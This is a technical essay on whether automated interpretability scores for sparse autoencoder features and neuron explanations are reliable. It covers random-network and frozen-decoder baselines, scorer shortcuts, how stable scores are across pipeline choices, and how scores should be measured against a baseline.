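The trained network has features of a different kind in its later layers. One feature in layer 20 fires on parts of surnames, including those of Lena Dunham and Angelina Jolie, with an entropy of 0.64 and a fuzzing score of 0.90. Another, in layer 16, fires on numbers used as identifiers, such as house numbers, with an entropy of 0.41 and a fuzzing score of 0.96.

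High entropy combined with a high score is more informative than high entropy alone. The noise control has the highest average entropy, but its features fire on many unrelated tokens, and no explanation predicts them. Four of the 16 features sampled from the trained network have an entropy above 0.4 and a fuzzing score above 0.8, while none of the 48 from the random networks or the 16 from the control do. Those cut-offs come from looking at the same 80 features, so they need testing on new ones, but Heap and colleagues describe the same pattern in their full sample.

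Entropy is also a rough measure of how abstract a feature is. The "May" feature, which fires on the month but not on the verb, would have an entropy of 0 even though it depends on context. A feature that fires on two unrelated words, such as the random-network feature for "looks" and "trail", has higher entropy but is no more abstract. A better test would measure how much a feature's activation depends on the surrounding text.

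### High scores with doubtful explanations

Several features in the random networks score highly with explanations that don't fit their printed examples. One feature in layer 16 has the explanation "Polite expressions of gratitude" and a fuzzing score of 0.946. Its five printed examples all contain the letters "cou", as in "Parcourez" and "couple", and none expresses gratitude. A feature in layer 28 fires on the name "Ethel" in its printed examples, but its explanation, which scores 0.937, is about organizations and places where people gather.

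These explanations may fit weaker activations, which the appendix doesn't show. Or the scorer may not have needed the explanation. For a single-token feature, the same word or fragment is marked in almost every correctly marked passage, while unrelated words are marked in the others. A scorer that sees several passages together could notice the repetition and accept those passages, whatever the explanation. Scoring the same features with shuffled explanations would show which is right.

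The noise control scored at chance, which helps to rule out a simpler cause, that the scorer relied on the number and position of the marks. Chen found that these cues reveal most of the answers in delphi, the library on which Heap and colleagues based their evaluation. The same code places the control's marks, so if the scorer had relied on the cues, the control would probably have scored well too. But the control has no repeated words under its marks, so it can't rule out that the scorer used repeated words.

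Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing fuzzing with detection to find explanations that identify the right tokens but miss the context. Such explanations should do well in fuzzing and less well in detection, especially for common tokens. The comparison doesn't help much here because Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks also have similar detection scores. A word such as "vegetables" is rare enough that its presence in a passage almost determines whether the feature is active.

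### Freezing one half of the SAE

A network can also keep its trained weights while part of the SAE stays random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three baselines of this kind, mainly using Gemma 2 2B. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. The baselines restrict one half and train the other:

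- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- The soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

These are stronger baselines than Cunningham and colleagues' random directions. A trained encoder can learn to use a random direction in a few consistent contexts, which would make the feature as sparse and as easy to explain as an ordinary one.

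For each SAE, Korznikov and colleagues randomly chose 200 features that were active often enough to test. GPT-4o mini wrote an explanation of each feature from up to 15 of its top-activating passages. It then used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active in each of 100 passages, 50 activating and 50 random non-activating. The score is its accuracy. Giving the same answer every time would score 0.50, so the mix of passages can't inflate the results.

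The abstract reports a score of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, but the text doesn't link the 0.87 to a particular baseline. The text gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 for a fully trained SAE of the same type (BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of tokens). The abstract's other two comparisons use different baselines, since the figure for finding concepts with single features matches the result for a frozen decoder, and the figure for editing the model's answers matches the result for a soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues don't show that any single baseline matches trained SAEs on all four of their measures, the fourth being reconstruction.

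The interpretability comparison is also the only one of the four that Korznikov and colleagues ran just once. If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two averages, each over 200 features, has a standard error of 0.01. A gap of 0.02 would then be twice the standard error, before allowing for variation between training runs. The gap is small, but we can't tell from one run whether it is zero.

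The frozen encoder did much worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so its average can't be higher than about 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79. The explanation describes when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. Interpretability scores therefore fell considerably when the firing patterns came from random projections, as they had for Cunningham and colleagues. Scores stayed high when the restriction was on the decoder, which is not shown to the scorer.

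### How much can a soft-frozen decoder learn?

A cosine of 0.8 leaves more room for learning than it may seem. If d₀ is a starting direction of length 1, a soft-frozen direction at the limit of its range is

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

where u is any direction of length 1 at right angles to d₀. Squaring the coefficients gives 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so 36% of the squared length can come from training.

This is a lot in high dimensions. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√2304 = 0.02. If the network has a meaningful direction at right angles to d₀, training can set u to that direction and reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, almost 30 times the typical value for a random pair.

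Korznikov and colleagues argue that soft-frozen directions are very unlikely to match real features. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of the SAE's 73,728 starting directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given target. This means the decoder can't closely reproduce an arbitrary target, but it could still learn something about the target, since a decoder direction can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it.

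The paper's own results suggest that the small permitted movement matters. It tests stricter limits on the same type of SAE in layer 12 of the model. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. Sparse probing tests whether the single feature that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, can classify new texts.

| Decoder | Squared length that can change | Explained variance | Sparse probing |
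|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 |
| Fully trained | No limit | 0.852 | 0.721 |

All the decoders in this table start from uniformly random directions. Letting 10% of the squared length change closes 62% of the gap in explained variance between the frozen and the fully trained decoder, and letting 36% change closes 84%. These soft-frozen decoders learn something useful for reconstruction, so they aren't random baselines in the same sense as the frozen one. Yet their sparse probing scores are slightly lower than the frozen decoder's, which suggests that this test is insensitive to what the decoder learns.

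Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 because the decoder directions of ordinary SAEs move little early in training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to where they started. They take this to suggest that SAEs reach good scores mainly through small adjustments to random directions. But it also weakens the baseline, because if an ordinary decoder stays close to its starting point for much of its training, a soft-frozen SAE is nearly an ordinary SAE, and we should expect similar scores.

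The frozen decoder is a cleaner test of whether learned directions matter, but it also contains information about the trained model. For the main experiments, Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations, which raised its explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570. Its encoder is fully trained, so its features can respond to contexts that the network learned to represent.

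The claim that these baselines match trained SAEs also needs qualifying. Across 30 comparisons covering two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at sparse probing in 21, and at editing the model's answers in 20. With only three training runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared the images that activated trained and random SAEs for CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Some trained features in two of the four layers showed clearer concepts, while many in the other two were ambiguous. They judged these images by eye, so the comparison doesn't test automated scores.

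### Measuring what a feature does

Scores based on a feature's effects can't be used to compare trained networks with random ones. Heap and colleagues note that a random network predicts text very badly whether it uses its own activations or the SAE's reconstruction of them, so it has no useful behaviour to preserve or change.

The comparison does make sense for random directions in a trained network if the interventions are equally strong, as Paulo and colleagues require for intervention scoring. Otherwise, researchers could make a random direction easy to describe by intervening on it strongly enough.

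Korznikov and colleagues used RAVEL, a test of causal editing. For a sentence such as "Paris is in France", the researchers transfer feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan. They also check that other facts about Paris, such as the language people speak there, stay the same. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

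In layer 12 of Gemma, this test separates most of the baselines from trained SAEs. A fully trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.720, the frozen encoder 0.641, and the frozen decoder about 0.56. But the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.728, which is consistent with it learning much of what an ordinary decoder learns.

In layer 19, all of the scores lie between 0.49 and 0.52, but this is weak evidence that random features work as well as learned ones. An edit that changed nothing would fail on the target fact and leave the others alone, so it would score about 0.5. One frozen decoder in Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and scored at chance in sparse probing, yet it scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. Where even the trained SAEs score close to 0.5, the test can't show whether learned directions are better.

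### What does a high score on a random feature show?

The explanation of the "vegetables" feature correctly names the word that the feature fires on, even though the network has random weights. Using that explanation, the scorer reached 0.960. This high score is misleading only if we treat it as evidence that training produced the feature.

Among the features sampled for the largest Pythia model, 7 of the 16 from the trained network have a fuzzing score of at least 0.9, as do 23 of the 48 from random networks and none of the 16 from the noise control. In this sample, such a score is therefore good evidence that a feature responds consistently to something in the text, but no evidence that the network learned to respond to it.

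Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover known features by training them on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When all directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but matched only 3 directions with a cosine above 0.8. Another type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. With more realistic frequencies, where a few directions are common and most are rare, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered between 7% and 9%. The directions have no meaning in language, so the experiment doesn't test explanations. It also assumes that directions occur independently, whereas real features do not.

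No such answer key exists for a real language model, and a high score for a random network can't provide one. Nor does that score show that the trained network's features are unimportant. A trained network also needs to represent the word "vegetables", and may use that feature to predict the next word, even if a random network contains a feature that looks the same. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. The high-entropy features in the later layers are evidence that SAEs do find more in trained networks, but an average interpretability score hides these features.

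## Does inflation change which features and methods look best?

Researchers often use scores to choose the best feature, explainer or SAE, and for that purpose only the order of the scores matters. Inflation can raise all the scores without changing their order, or it can put them in the wrong order. The available experiments show inflated scores, but they don't establish whether inflation also changes the order. They do show that routine choices, such as which passages to sample, can change the order even without inflation.

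### Equal and unequal bonuses

Suppose three features have the following scores, and a flaw in the test then adds a bonus to each.

| Feature | Score without the flaw | With an equal bonus | With unequal bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 |

The average rises from 0.30 to 0.60 in both cases, but the unequal bonuses reverse the order. So we can't tell from the average inflation whether a ranking is still correct.

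Inflation plausibly differs between features. The rule that predicts activity only on the centre token scores best for features that fire on one token at a steady strength, so a scorer that used the centre position as a cue would inflate the scores of those features more than those of others.

A flaw in the scoring can also make a correct ranking harder to detect. Suppose a cue reveals the answers to half the items in a yes-or-no test, and two explainers would score 0.70 and 0.60 on the other half. Their totals are 0.85 and 0.80. The gap between them has halved, so if the noise per item stays the same, a researcher needs about four times as many items to detect the difference.

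### A test for reordering

Chen tested whether the centre cue reorders features, using the 49 features that had both stored Neuronpedia snippets and natural windows. Jev produced simulation scores for each feature on both sets. Chen then computed the rank correlation of the stored-snippet scores with the centre rule's scores, and with the natural-window scores. Before the analysis, Chen had decided to count the cue as harmful only if the first correlation was higher and the uncertainty interval for the difference excluded zero.

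The stored-snippet scores correlated more strongly with the natural-window scores (0.732) than with the centre rule (0.512). This is the opposite of the pattern expected if inflation changed the ranking, so the test did not show reordering.

The correlation of 0.512 shows that Jev's scores follow the way Neuronpedia crops its snippets. Part of this correlation may be harmless, because features that suit the centre rule may also be easier to predict in any text. After Chen controlled for the centre rule's scores, the stored-snippet and natural-window scores still correlated at 0.710.

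However, the two sets don't rank the features identically. Chen split each set in half and compared the halves, which gave ceilings of 0.925 and 0.888, both above 0.732. So noise within the sets probably doesn't explain all the disagreement between them. The cue might explain some of it, and so might other differences between the snippets and the windows.

For fuzzing, Chen compared the accuracy of three language-model scorers on each feature with that of the centre rule. The rank correlations were −0.20, −0.17 and −0.19, with intervals that included zero. These results give no sign that the cue favoured particular features, but the rule was right on almost every item, so its accuracy varied little across features and a correlation would have been hard to detect.

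### Why the average fell

Jev's mean score fell from 0.478 on the stored snippets to 0.331 on the natural windows, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The difference of 0.147 can't be attributed to the cue alone, because the snippets are also shorter, and 20 of a feature's 25 snippets activate it, while half of its ten windows come from random places.

Suppose a feature fires once in each activating passage, always at the same strength, and a scorer finds every firing but also wrongly picks 2% of the other tokens. On 25 snippets, it finds 20 firings and makes about 8 mistakes, which gives a correlation of 0.84. On ten windows, it finds 5 firings and makes about 13 mistakes, and the correlation drops to 0.53, even though the scorer has the same error rates and uses no cue in either case.

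Length alone does not seem to explain the fall, because Jev still scored 0.476 on the passages that Chen made by joining four snippets, which average 74 tokens and are slightly longer than the natural windows. This is only a partial check, because the joined passages also have more frequent activation peaks. Each contains one to three snippets that activate the feature, which gives roughly one peak per 40 tokens, compared with one per 128 in the natural windows. They also keep a position cue. A cleaner test would use windows of the same length with the same number of firings, and vary only where the peaks fall.

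### What the test could have missed

Chen's criterion for harm is demanding because the cue must predict the stored-snippet scores better than the natural-window scores do. A cue that changed some features' ranks would not meet the criterion if most of the original order remained.

Chen measured how demanding the test is by mixing the centre rule's scores with the natural-window scores for 49 features. The test first found harm when the centre rule had a weight of 0.6, in four of five runs, and found it in every run only from a weight of 0.7. It would therefore have missed a cue that contributed half of the mixture.

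This check used artificial rankings, and Chen had no real data set with a known reordering to try the test on. The experiment also covered only one scorer and one SAE. In that setting, the cue is unlikely to determine the whole ranking, but smaller changes are still quite possible.

### Which explanation wins?

A cue could also change which of a feature's explanations scores best. This matters to anyone comparing explainers. Chen tested for this using all 105 explanations that Neuronpedia had for the 49 features, most of which had two.

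Jev scored each explanation on both sets. The explanation that won on the stored snippets also won on the natural windows for 36 of the 49 features, compared with about 24 expected by chance, and the winner changed for the other 13. Chen had planned to report a reordering if the winner changed for at least a quarter of the features and for more features than noise in the scores would produce.

The second condition failed. Chen split each set in half at random, and the two halves gave different winners for 25% of features on the stored snippets and 31% on the natural windows. A half from one set and a half from the other gave different winners for 29%. Changing the type of passage therefore changed the winner about as often as resampling the same type did.

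With ten natural windows per feature, each half has only five. Two explanations of the same feature are often similar, so one unusual window can decide which scores higher. If some features had a clear winner and the winner were random for the rest, the random ones would produce disagreement half the time, so a disagreement of 28% would mean that more than half of the features had random winners. Chen's test can't show whether the cue changes the winner until there are enough windows to identify a winner reliably on one set.

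The level did change in this test. Of the 105 explanations, 90 scored higher on the stored snippets.

### How much do scores change when the pipeline changes?

The experiment with reworded explanations was one part of a broader study of instability by van der Ben and colleagues, who were not looking for cues. They used SAEs from Pythia-160M and from Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and scored up to 267 features in each experiment. They varied four parts of the pipeline, one at a time:

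- the corpus (general web text from two collections, Wikipedia, or computer code)
- the draw, meaning which ten passages the pipeline samples from a feature's 100 most activating ones
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation

They measured simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity is high when a feature's strongest activations all come from passages that express the explained concept.

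Their main measure of reliability, the share of variation that is stable between features, is called the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between features, and σ²_within is the variance of one feature's score when the pipeline changes. If feature A scores 0.8 and 0.6 on two draws and feature B scores 0.4 and 0.2, the estimated ICC is 0.78. Estimates can be negative when features differ less than expected from noise alone. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

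| What varies | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The low values for the corpus partly reflect real differences, since a feature may respond to something in code that never occurs on Wikipedia. Such differences can't explain why simulation has almost no reliability across draws, because those passages all come from the same corpus.

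One feature shows that the explanations aren't causing the simulation scores to vary. All five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and mathematical expressions, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time.

Fuzzing is unreliable in every row. Its average score was 0.51 to 0.57 in the conditions tested, and when most features score that close to chance, even a little noise gives a low ICC. These low averages also make it unlikely that the scorer gained much from a cue in the marks. Fuzzing worked poorly in this pipeline, but it might be more reliable in one where it scores higher.

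### Did the draws change the order or only the level?

The ICC for draws combines the two kinds of harm in one number. In the example above, subtracting 0.3 from both features' scores on the second draw reduces the ICC from 0.78 to 0.12, even though A still scores higher than B on both draws.

Such shifts occurred on Pythia, where the average simulation score was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on the five draws. If each feature's passages were an independent sample, averaging over more than 200 features would remove most of this variation. The Apertus averages were nearly the same on each draw, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Scores for two unrelated sets of features are unlikely to rise and fall together by chance, so the way the code built the draws probably caused the shifts. For example, a shared random seed may have selected the same ranks in the same order for every feature.

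Top-k overlap is a better test of the ranking because it ignores shifts that affect every feature equally. It takes the k highest-scoring features under each of two conditions and divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. With N features, two random lists would overlap by about k/(2N − k) on average. Van der Ben and colleagues report lift, which is the observed overlap divided by this value, so a lift of 1 matches chance.

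Changing the draw changed the ranking of features as well as the level of their scores. For the ten best features on Pythia, simulation had a lift of 0.82 across draws. Two lists of ten shared about a third of a feature on average, so the top features on one draw did not help predict those on another. On Apertus, the lift was 0.97. Across paraphrases, detection on Pythia had a lift of 42.87, or nine shared features out of ten.

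How far this applies to simulation in general is less certain. The paper describes token-by-token predictions, but its printed prompt specifies one number per text. If each score is a correlation over only ten texts, its standard error from chance alone is about 0.33. A correlation over hundreds of tokens might be much more stable.

Detection is also coarse here. It uses ten activating and ten non-activating passages, so changing one verdict moves the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation between features on a single draw. Averaging would help. If draws are independent, the average of m draws has a reliability of

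mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the ICC for one draw. For detection on Pythia, with ρ = 0.18, it takes about 5 draws to reach 0.5 and 14 to reach 0.75. For simulation, where the estimate is at or below zero, the formula gives no number of draws that would be enough.

### When is a gap larger than the noise?

These results also matter for comparisons with baselines, because a gap between a method and its baseline means little if another draw could easily reverse it. Which noise matters depends on how a researcher makes the comparison.

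Scoring a method and its baseline on the same items removes the noise they share. Suppose the method scores 0.20, 0.50 and 0.10 on three draws of items, and the baseline scores 0.15, 0.45 and 0.05. The gap is 0.05 on every draw, so the large variation in scores doesn't cast doubt on it. But comparing the method on the second draw with the baseline on the third gives a gap of 0.45, and swapping the draws gives −0.35. Repeating the same-item comparison over several draws shows how much the gap itself varies. Van der Ben and colleagues report how much scores vary, so their results apply most directly to comparisons that don't use the same items.

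Van der Ben and colleagues found that four pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance in scores than SAE type did, for every metric and both models. In their detailed results, SAE type accounted for at most 3% of the variance, except for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15%. The main text gives somewhat different shares. When papers use different pipelines, a higher score in a new paper may therefore come from its corpus or sample.

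The choice of metric can also determine which SAE scores best. Of the three SAE types tested on Apertus, BatchTopK had the lowest average simulation score (0.51, compared with 0.64 and 0.68) and the highest average detection score (0.70, compared with 0.62 for both of the others).

The explainers' average scores were close. In simulation, GPT-4o mini scored 0.01 higher than Gemini Flash on Pythia and 0.04 higher on Apertus. In detection, it scored 0.006 lower on Pythia and 0.006 higher on Apertus. Differences this small can't show which explainer is better without repeated comparisons on the same items.

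### Comparing types of SAE

Averages for a whole SAE can be much steadier than scores for single features. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The automated-interpretability score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and Chanin calculates that two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 for the gap to be reliable. SAEBench uses detection, so this fits the Pythia results, where the average detection score moved by less than 0.02 across the five draws.

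Training the same SAE design again produces a different SAE, so even a steady score can fail to separate two designs. Chanin trained four variants of one type of SAE, each from three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants clearly larger than chance, and automated interpretability was not one of them. The metrics' rankings of these similar SAEs were also almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for SAEs that differed more. Interpretability scores may therefore detect large differences between designs but miss the small ones that researchers often want to measure.

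A constant "no" scores higher on SAEBench when features fire less often, so sparser SAEs can get a larger bonus. In an SAE with 16,384 features, increasing the number active per token from 32 to 128 raises the share of random windows in which a given feature fires from about 4% to 15%, if firings are independent. The average score for a constant "no" then falls from 0.69 to 0.61. A judge that answers "None" whenever an explanation is unclear would give the sparser SAE a higher score, even if both SAEs' explanations were equally unclear.

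Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs at several levels of sparsity, with comparable baselines at each, because many of their metrics correlate strongly with sparsity. Comparing designs at equal sparsity would also remove most of the difference in the constant-answer score.

Some researchers have already used these scores to argue for a design. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) reports that two standard types of SAE tend to become less interpretable with 128 active features than with 32, while a new hierarchical type scores almost the same at both levels. The lower constant-answer score could explain part of the decline in the standard types but not the lack of one in the hierarchical SAE, which favours the new design. However, the comparison uses only one hierarchical SAE, and Chanin's results show why it would be important to retrain it from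 other seeds.

An error in one benchmark's ranking can also spread to new benchmarks. *CE-Bench* (2025) scores 36 SAEs of six types and uses SAEBench's results as the ground truth. It finds that two types, top-k and p-anneal, consistently do best, which closely matches SAEBench. If SAEBench had ranked those types highly because of their sparsity, a new benchmark would look accurate because it matched a biased ranking.

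Van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the evaluation with several draws to check its stability before comparing methods. They ask for an ICC of at least 0.5 and a top-k lift of at least 2. The second threshold is low for short lists. With 239 features, two lists of ten can reach a lift of 2 while sharing fewer than one feature on average. Selecting individual features would require a much higher overlap.

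## What score counts as evidence for an explanation?

A score is evidence for an explanation only if the same test would have given a lower score without the explanation. No fixed threshold can guarantee this, because baselines differ so much between tests. Researchers have still used fixed thresholds from the start. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had explanations with a simulation score of at least 0.8. According to GPT-4, these explanations covered most of what activated the neurons strongly. OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring explanation describes only a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

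### Testing the explanations that scored 0.8

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly chose 300 of the about 1,700 neurons above the threshold. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else.

To find cases where a neuron should fire but doesn't, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each one. To find cases where it fires but shouldn't, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

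The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50, meaning that the neurons didn't activate on about a third of the phrases that should have activated them, and about half of their activations were on phrases the explanations didn't cover. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", tended not to activate on days that didn't follow the word "on", and it also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another, explained as small or minor changes, responded about as strongly to major ones.

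The explanations still scored far better than explanations paired with random neurons, with an average F1 of 0.56 compared to 0.00. An explanation can therefore beat a shuffled baseline by a wide margin and still be wrong much of the time.

Part of the low recall may come from a broader definition of firing. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI's claim was about the strongest activations. The low precision is harder to excuse, although some of the phrases GPT-3.5 listed may be rare in real text. Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the simulation score, but only among neurons that scored at least 0.8. A higher score among these neurons didn't mean a better explanation, but this doesn't show that the scores are useless over their full range.

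Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output. Suppose they run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but set some neurons to the activations they had on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. They built tasks like this for numbers, verbs, locations and other common concepts. They selected the neurons to change by explanation score, at random, or by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the relevant tokens.

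Choosing neurons by explanation score worked no better than choosing them at random, except for numbers. Choosing them by tokens worked much better on every task. This method resembles a token-list baseline because it uses the neurons' activations on words rather than explanations.

These results don't refute explanations of when neurons fire, because a neuron can respond reliably to something and still have little effect on the output. The team found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the answer, so it tested groups of neurons instead of individual explanations. But the results are a good reason not to use simulation scores to choose which neurons to edit.

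### Why a wrong explanation can score highly

Huang and colleagues show with an example how a poor explanation can get a perfect simulation score. A neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five top-activating passages and five random ones. The top passages all contain "2000", so the error shows only if "2001" happens to occur in the test. If a share p of ordinary passages contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

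1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

For p = 1%, this is 4.9%. If the top passages don't mention 2001 either, a perfect simulator gets a correlation of 1 about 95% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of "2000" and "2001", the explanation's precision would be 0.5.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Tuomas Oikarinen, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng, tests whether metrics can detect errors of this kind. Each input has a label, 1 if it contains the concept in the explanation and 0 if it doesn't. The missing-labels test randomly changes about half of the 1s to 0s, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test randomly changes 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s. A metric passes a test on a neuron if its score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass overall, it must pass on more than 90% of neurons, both real ones and simulated ones that match their concept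 perfectly.

The researchers also used neurons whose correct concept they already knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. They paired each neuron with correct and incorrect concepts, scored the pairs with each metric, and measured how well the metric ranked the correct pairs above the rest. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets about 0.

| Metric | Real neurons passed, missing labels | Real neurons passed, extra labels | Ranking of correct concepts |
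|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top-and-random set | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |

Of the 18 metrics tested, five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union. Intersection over union always ranks explanations in the same order as F1. One weakness of cosine similarity is that its value changes when a constant is added to every activation.

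Correlation passes when the inputs are a uniform sample but fails when they mix top-activating and random inputs, as OpenAI's did. Oversampling the strongest activations makes correlation behave more like recall, which never falls when an explanation becomes broader. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why explanations with very high simulation scores did poorly in Huang's tests.

These checks are easy to pass, since a drop of 0.002 counts as much as a drop of 0.5. They also change only the explanation's labels, not the test items, so they can't detect a cue in how the items were built. Correlation passes both checks, yet always predicting the centre token scored 0.73 on Neuronpedia's stored passages, so scores from a sound metric still need to be compared with a baseline.

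### Measuring from the baseline

One way to include the baseline in the score is to compute what share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score the explanation covers. With s for the score and b for the baseline, this rescaled excess is

excess = (s − b) / (1 − b)

A balanced accuracy of 0.90 is 80% of the way from chance to a perfect score, since (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. This measures how well the explanations separate activating passages from others. SAEs with partly random features score 0.87, and measured from that baseline, 0.90 is only 23% of the way to a perfect score (0.03/0.13 = 0.23). This second figure measures how much full training of the SAE adds to the separation, so its being lower is not a criticism of the explanations.

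Data from Huang and colleagues show that a score can rise while the excess falls. They fitted a linear rule that uses the activations of several neurons to predict whether a text fits an explanation. In one version the neurons had explanations similar to the one being tested, and in the other they were chosen at random.

| Neurons used | F1, random neurons | F1, similar explanations | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
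| 1 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

F1 is highest with 16 neurons, but 16 random neurons do nearly as well, so most of the advantage that explanations gave in choosing smaller sets of neurons is gone.

The excess becomes noisy when the baseline is high, because its denominator is small. If the scores of 0.90 and 0.87 each had a standard error of 0.007, the excess of 0.23 would have a standard error of about 0.07. The excess is also hard to interpret when the baseline scores higher. The stored fuzzing scorers reached 0.838 and the centre rule reached 0.979, which gives an excess of −6.7. The size of that number means little, so reporting the two scores is clearer.

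### Which baseline to subtract

The same system can look very different depending on the baseline it is compared with. This happens in natural language inference, where a model judges whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model that saw only the hypothesis. It did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of ten datasets. On one of those six, it also beat the best published system, by 86.6% to 80.6%.

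On SNLI, a large dataset for which crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, always giving the most common answer was right 34.3% of the time. The hypothesis-only model reached 69.0% and the best system 89.3%. The best system's excess, meaning its share of the possible improvement over a baseline, is 0.84 over the most common answer but 0.65 over the hypothesis-only model. Poliak and colleagues recommend the hypothesis-only baseline because it includes everything a model could learn without doing the task. Researchers still train hypothesis-only models, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

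If a test of an explanation has several shortcuts, subtracting the score of a weak one still gives the explanation credit for the others. The fair baseline is the strongest one that removes the information in question, chosen from candidates the researcher listed before seeing the results. Searching for a baseline afterwards makes it look stronger than it is, because some useless rule will fit the test items by luck.

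The baseline also has to match the claim, so an explanation credited with capturing context has to beat the token list.

### When subtraction misleads

Ranking explanations only by their excess over the token list's score can put a correct explanation at the bottom. Suppose a feature fires on every "Chris" and nothing else, and both the explanation "the word Chris" and the token list score 0.98. The excess is zero because the explanation adds nothing to the list, even though it is correct. Evaluating explanations of such features therefore requires the raw score as well.

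Probing research has the same problem. A probe is a small model trained to read a property, such as part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy may only show that the probe memorised which words are usually nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving each word a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

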